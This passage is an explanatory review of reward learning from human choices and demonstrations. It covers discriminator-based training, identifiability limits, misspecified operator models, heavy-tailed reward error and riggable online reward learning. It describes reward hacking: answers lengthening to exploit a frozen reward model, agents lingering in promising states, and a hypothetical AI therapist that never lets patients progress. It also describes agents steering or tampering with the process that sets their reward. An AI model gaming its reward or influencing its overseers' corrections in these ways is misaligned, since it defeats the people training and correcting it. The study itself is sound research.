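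The demonstrations came from a model, GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child, giving 4,000 demonstrations. A smaller set had 500. Wiliński and colleagues used the demonstrations to train one model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer both audiences, with a separate discriminator for each audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen model. The win rates below leave out ties.

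With 4,000 demonstrations, supervised training won 79.0% of comparisons, and adding PARED raised this to 85.8%. With 500, the figures were 57.9% and 65.5%. PARED without the supervised stage won 72.1% with 4,000 demonstrations, less than supervised training alone, and 64.6% with 500.

These results come from *online* training, in which the discriminator is refitted to the model's recent answers before each update. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the discriminator and started from the supervised model, the model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, and its win rate fell to 58.1%. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, so the answers were already long enough before this training.

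The discriminator's weights explain the growth. For adult users, its log-odds that an answer was a demonstration included the terms

$$2.57\,\ell+2.75\,\ell^2$$

where ℓ is the answer's length divided by 2,048 tokens. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises ℓ from 0.28 to 0.72 and the log-odds by about 2.4. Leaving aside the products of length with other features, this is enough to raise D from 50% to 91%, whatever the extra text contains.

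By the end of training, when the frozen discriminator compared a demonstration with one of the model's answers, it rated the demonstration higher only about 8% of the time. A designer can watch for the ratings to reverse like this during training without asking anyone to judge the answers.

With online training, answers grew only from 553 tokens to 648. Once the model's answers are longer than the demonstrations, length distinguishes the two, and refitting the reward model reduces the reward for length. In a direct comparison, Gemini preferred the online model to the frozen one 84.2% of the time. Frozen reward models had also failed in Atari, but nobody could identify the fault there from the reward model's weights.

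Wiliński and colleagues then removed length from the feature map and repeated the runs:

| Starting model | Length included | Frozen | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Supervised | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Without the length feature, freezing the discriminator did almost no harm. Nearly all the benefit of online training after the supervised stage therefore came from closing this loophole. A designer could have closed it by deleting the feature, but only after suspecting that length was the problem, which online training did not require. Runs that started from the original model never had the same runaway growth, yet they also did better without length. Wiliński and colleagues evaluated the runs with and without length in separate batches, so small differences between them mean little.

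It is less clear how much the model gains from learning a reward from the demonstrations. The simplest alternative is to reward the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Using it instead of the learned reward after supervised training lowered Qwen's win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, so the demonstrations contained useful information about how to weigh the features. With Gemma 3 4B, however, the simple average reached 75.9% and PARED only 61.8%.

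PARED's gains may not come from closer imitation either. After supervised training, Qwen's answers were already very similar to the demonstrations on the eight features. PARED roughly tripled a statistical measure of the distance between the answers and the demonstrations, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the win rate rose. Gemini was the only judge of quality, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect its bias toward certain styles or lengths.

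## What a limited record of choices can determine

Some of the failures in the earlier cases came from too little data, and further comparisons fixed them. Others would remain even with unlimited data, because the same choices fit several accounts of what the operator wants. The theory of reward learning describes which accounts a record of choices can rule out, and what a designer has to assume to choose among the rest.

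### Several rewards for one policy

Suppose a chemical plant can run at low, medium or high output. At low or medium output, the operator can pick either of those two levels for the next minute. The plant sometimes starts a shift at high output, but it always drops to medium a minute later. The operator picks medium every time, and at least three rewards explain this:

| Reward | Low | Medium | High |
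|---|---|---|---|
| More output is better | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| High output is dangerous | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Nothing matters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Now engineers install a pump that can take the plant from medium to high for a minute. An agent trained on "more output is better" would use the pump at every chance, and one trained on "high output is dangerous" would never use it. The log is consistent with both rewards, because the operator never had that choice.

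Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state:

$$(P_{\text{op}}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\text{op}})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P_op and P_a give the probabilities of the next state under the operator's action and under an alternative a. The product (I − γP_op)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted reward the operator would collect from that state onward. On average, the next state under the operator's action must be worth at least as much as the next state under a.

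With γ = 0.9, medium is worth 10 and low is worth 9 under both of the first two rewards in the table, so picking medium passes. High is worth 2 + 9 = 11 if more output is better, and −2 + 9 = 7 if high output is dangerous. Once the pump is available, staying at medium is therefore optimal only if high output is dangerous.

A reward of zero everywhere always fits the record, since it makes every policy optimal. To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the operator's action beats the next-best one by a wide margin. They also preferred small rewards. In the plant, the margin doesn't depend on the reward for high output, so the preference for small rewards would set that reward to 0. High would then be worth 9, and the agent would leave the pump alone, which may be the right decision but isn't supported by anything in the log.

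Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants to imitate the operator doesn't need the operator's true reward. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, for example, holds without recovering it. The true reward matters when the agent has options the operator lacked, or when the designer wants to know what the operator was trying to achieve.

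A noisy operator's choices also show how much more the operator values one option than another. But different rewards can fit the same choices, which matters if the agent weighs the future differently from the operator. Suppose one valve setting gives a reward immediately and another gives a reward a minute later. The operator's discount factor is 0.5 per minute, and the choices imply that the immediate option is worth 2 more to the operator. Immediate and delayed rewards of 3 and 2 fit (3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2), and so do rewards of 5 and 6 (5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2). An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should take the immediate reward in the first case (3 against 1.8) and wait in the second (5 against 5.4).

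*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, unless the operator and the agent discount identically over every horizon that can occur, there is some environment where the reward remains too ambiguous to determine the agent's best policy. This matters in practice because most methods assume that people discount by a constant factor per step, while Skalse and Abate note that behavioural research suggests they do not.

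Observing the operator in a second environment can help. If both valve settings produced their payoffs immediately, the operator would favour the first if the payoffs were 3 and 2, and the second if they were 5 and 6.

### Goals and mistakes

All this assumes that the designer knows how the operator turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

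Any reward then fits any behaviour. If an operator always runs the tank too hot, they may want high output and plan well, or they may want a cool tank and misread the gauge. Some explanations are degenerate and still predict every action perfectly:

- The reward is 1 for whatever the operator does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner ignores it and does what the operator does.
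- The reward is −1 for whatever the operator does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The first explanation uses the literal reward for matching the operator. This reward fits the recorded choices perfectly but contains no information about why the operator made them.

Watching the operator in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a suitable planner can explain the behaviour there too. The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the agent follows, some reward consistent with the record gives it at least half the greatest possible regret.

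Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate explanations, so these are always among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few extra lines, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an operator who wants high output from one who hates it and always chooses the actions that are worst by their own preferences.

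They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept is much more complex. It has to specify every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which that explanation is one character long.

They conclude that a designer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from observation alone. Every method in the earlier cases relied on such assumptions. The Boltzmann model, for example, is based on the assumption that people are always more likely to choose better options.

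### How much a reasonable assumption restores

One way to arrive at an assumption about how people plan is to watch them in tasks where the goal is already known. If an operator is trying to reach a marked exit and keeps taking a longer route, the detour is evidence about how the operator plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) studied this approach, along with a version that replaces known goals with other assumptions. Skalse and Abate report that it ran into significant practical difficulties.

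Another reply is that the assumed model of the operator only has to be approximately correct. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one result against this reply and one for it. The result against it is that, for any data set with continuous actions, there is a possible operator who differs very little from the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this operator by changing the probabilities of only the actions in the data. A real operator is unlikely to differ from the model in this way, for example by having a special habit at a valve setting of 41.73% but not at 41.74%.

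The favourable result assumes that the log-probability of each choice curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters θ change. Roughly, once an increase in a parameter has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_{\text{inferred}}-\theta_{\text{true}}\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{operator},\text{model})$$

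where the divergence is an average over the states the operator visits. Halving the error in the model of the operator halves the bound.

The guarantee is weakest for highly consistent operators, though, because c can then be very small. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better one. If the reward gap is small enough that p never exceeds 75%, c is 0.19, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the typical error in the gap to about 0.33. If p can reach 99%, c is 0.0099 and the limit rises to 1.4.

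Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of the operator did not cause large errors in the inferred reward in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including with human demonstrations. But they also found a simple navigation problem that violates their assumption. Some errors are also worse than others, and Skalse and Abate cite work showing that a wrong guess about which options the operator was choosing from can be catastrophic.

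A bias the designer understands can help them infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person with a hole nearby and two possible rewards beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism learns which reward the person prefers, while one who assumes the person is rational may misjudge how much they mind falling in.

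### Treating means as ends

People comparing two clips may favour the one that looks more promising, as the annotator did in Montezuma's Revenge, and the reward model then rewards the promising position itself. This misunderstanding seems common enough to analyse separately.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show with a three-state example how much damage this can do. Suppose a plant makes batches of a chemical:

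1. While the plant waits for raw material, it earns 0 per minute. A delivery arrives with probability ε each minute.
2. The reactor then heats up, which costs 1 for every minute it is hot. The agent can make the batch or keep the reactor hot.
3. A finished batch earns M, and the plant goes back to waiting.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle takes 102 minutes on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per minute. Keeping the reactor hot forever earns −1 per minute, the worst possible result.

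Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 for a hot reactor. Making batches then earns (100 + 5)/102 = 1.03 per minute, but keeping the reactor hot earns 5, so the agent never makes a batch. A reward of 1 for the hot reactor would have the same effect, although a batch earns 100 times as much.

This happens only because deliveries are rare. If they arrived with probability 0.1, a cycle would take 12 minutes, making batches would earn 105/12 = 8.75 a minute under the same learned reward, and the agent would make them. Marklund and colleagues find that a task is vulnerable when the agent can't often return to the states with high reward, and can stay in or return to a state that is worth little in itself but leads to them.

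They also show how ordinary comparisons can produce such a reward. In their model, a person judges a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, assuming the best possible actions from there. The standard method assumes that the person considers only the rewards. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the standard method with unlimited data learns the value of each state instead of its reward. For the plant, it learns 97 for a hot reactor and 99 for a finished batch, relative to 0 for waiting.

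Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. In the example, about 2% value in the mixture is enough to keep the agent from making batches. More comparisons probably wouldn't correct this if the operator kept judging a hot reactor by the batch they expected afterward.

Marklund and colleagues connect this to Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to the key. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward model trained on transcripts might reward each one-minute success. The AI therapist could then earn the most reward by never moving on to longer periods, because a cured patient would provide no more of these successes.

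The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the therapist is hypothetical. A general result would need a broader definition of mixing reward with value, which Marklund and colleagues leave to future work. FLORA's reward avoids the problem because the agent loses as much reward by slipping back as it gained by making progress.

### Low error and high regret

A reward model can have a low average error and still lead to high regret, as with the feeding robot. The relation between the two can be derived in a few lines.

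Let e be the average error of the learned reward over the data. For any policy, let C be the largest ratio between the share of time the policy spends on some combination of state and action and that combination's share of the data. The error can then inflate or deflate the policy's average reward by at most C × e. The trained policy is the best one under the learned reward, so

$$\text{regret}\ \le\ (C_{\text{best}}+C_{\text{trained}})\,e$$

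where regret is the average reward lost per step.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the feeding robot's spoon is behind the person's head in 0.1% of the data. A reward model that gives these states 1 instead of 0, and is right everywhere else, has an average error of 0.001. But an agent that always keeps the spoon there is in these states 1,000 times as often as they occur in the data, so it can lose the entire reward.

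High regret is impossible when the average error e is small compared with the rarest state-action combination's share of the data. With ten combinations that each make up 10% of the data, C is at most 10, and an e of 0.001 limits regret to 0.02. With millions of combinations, some will be so rare that no achievable error gives a useful limit. More data of the same kind reduces e but leaves C unchanged.

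A further difficulty arises when the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly. If the feeding robot's reward model could only learn a straight line, for example, the best line would slope one way for data from in front of the mouth and the other way for data from behind it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point about language models. A reward model fitted to the initial policy's answers is no longer the best available fit once training has changed those answers, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

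Designers often try to keep C small by penalising KL divergence from the initial policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the penalty works only for some kinds of error. If the error is independent of the true reward and *light-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are vanishingly rare, optimising the learned reward under the penalty improves the true reward. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are less rare, a policy can score arbitrarily high on the learned reward despite the penalty, with almost no improvement in the true reward.

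For example, suppose errors larger than x occur in a fraction 1/x² of the initial policy's outputs. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces such an output 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average learned reward by at least 1,000. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is only about 0.02 nats, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more common these outputs have become. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 500,000 nats.

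Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee for penalised training that avoids this problem. It measures divergence using the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so making a one-in-a-trillion output common incurs an extremely large penalty.

### Operators who fall short or are still learning

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes an operator who is optimal or close to it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes several imperfect operators, each with a declared limit on how far they fall short of the best policy. A reward is *feasible* if every operator's shortfall under that reward is within their limit.

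Suppose three valve settings, A, B and C, have rewards that are at least 0 and add up to 1. If one operator always uses A, and A's reward is within 0.1 of the highest, the rewards could be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If a second operator always uses B, and B's reward is also within 0.1 of the highest, those rewards are ruled out because B's is 0.5 below A's. Rewards of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 are still possible.

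Each new operator either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new operator spends enough time on combinations of state and action that the existing records don't cover, and has a strict enough limit. For example, if the existing records cover 20 combinations and the new operator spends 30% of their time on others, a limit below 0.3/20 = 0.015 is strict enough.

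They also prove that imperfect operators can be enough to identify the rewards that make the best policy optimal, or nearly so. This is possible if some mixture of the operators' behaviour comes close to the best policy. It is also possible when no operator is near the best, provided that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with some operator's limit and the limits are nearly exact. Under the same conditions as the first result, the error of the maximum-entropy method and of methods based on ranking the operators can stay large.

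A constant reward always remains feasible, because no operator can fall short of the best when everything earns the same. Kim and colleagues need additional rules to exclude it. The limits on how far each operator falls short must also come from outside the record, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest, so someone has to know how good each operator is before knowing what that operator is trying to do.

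An operator's skill may also change while the agent is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies operators who are still learning, including *no-regret* learners, who may make any mistakes at first as long as their average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An observer who predicts that such a learner's latest action is the best one will do nearly as well as the learner, but no method can reliably recover the rewards. For example, once an operator has settled on the best valve setting, the log looks much the same whether the alternative was slightly worse or disastrous.

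The other kind of learner keeps choosing noisily, following the Boltzmann model, while their estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. The observer can then recover the rewards from how often the learner takes each action. Suppose an operator picks A half the time for the first 100 choices and 75% of the time from then on. With β = 1, the true gap between the rewards is 1.10. After 1,000 choices, the overall frequency of 72.5% implies a gap of 0.97, and after 10,000 choices the estimate is 1.09. The early mistakes matter less as the record grows, and the continuing noise provides the information about the size of the gap. The observer must know β, and the result doesn't cover an operator whose noise disappears with practice.

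### Operators who disagree

The theory so far treats the operator's goal as fixed, even when it is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann collected psychological evidence that people's judgements about goals and rationality are less stable. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values.

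These studies concern opinions, and operators probably agree more about tasks with a clear outcome. In the Atari experiments, the researchers could calculate the contractors' error rate because they could check answers against the game's score. Where people disagree about the right answer, nobody can calculate an error rate or tell a disagreement from a mistake.

Pooling the answers hides disagreement between operators. Suppose three of a plant's four shifts prefer setting A to setting B in 90% of comparisons, and the fourth prefers B in 90%. Each shift's answers imply a reward gap of ln 9, or 2.2. Together, the shifts pick A in 70% of comparisons, which implies a gap of 0.85. The reward model therefore represents a mild preference for A that none of the shifts has. An agent trained on it would give up A too readily for a small advantage elsewhere.

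Feasible sets can also hide conflicts between operators' goals. The set is never empty, because a constant reward is consistent with any choices. When goals conflict, the rewards that remain are ones under which the operators' different choices are about equally good. The designer can detect the conflict only by keeping the operators' records separate and comparing the rewards they imply.

### Learning a reward while acting on it

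An agent that acts while its reward is still being learned can affect the evidence it learns from. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Banking has a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother guarantees the goal with the higher reward. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward it learns.

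The researchers tested this in a small grid world. The agent could collect money (10 points for a banker) or a stethoscope (1 point for a doctor), and each move subtracted 0.1 points. Visiting a parent fixed the agent's reward. If it visited neither, its reward was the average of the two rewards. They stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, and the agent knew in advance how likely each answer was. The table compares the score the agent expected with its score under the correct reward. The last column is for an agent that always used the answer the mother would give.

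| Parents' answers | What the agent did | Expected score | Correct score | Mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody, took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely | Asked the father, followed his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, equally likely | Asked the father, followed his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

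When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking because an answer would have replaced a half-share in the money with a single point. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to ask her even though it already knew the answer, and lost 0.4 points whichever career was right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the rewards are suitably relabeled, every riggable process can similarly lead the agent to accept a result that is worse under every possible reward.

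When the answers were independent, the process was not riggable, because each parent was equally likely to give either answer. The agent still asked the father because he was closer, and it got the wrong answer half the time. A chess example shows that this weaker kind of influence can be serious. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. If it can reverse the reward before the toss, the chance of being rewarded for a white win stays at 50%, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

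A process is safer if it is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the correct reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues give a general way to achieve this. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time has an incentive to write the reward itself. Telling it instead to maximise the reward that someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on removes this incentive, because the agent learns nothing about that reward by tampering with the envelope. The agent in the last column of the table followed this kind of instruction.

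However, the designer must define the hypothetical situation precisely and in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Yet annotators corrected the Atari agents' exploits by making such modifications.

Those agents had little to gain from influencing the annotators, because the reward model changed only once every 100,000 steps, which is probably far longer than the period over which they weighed future rewards. An agent that works beside its operator for months and plans far enough ahead to account for the next correction would have more to gain.
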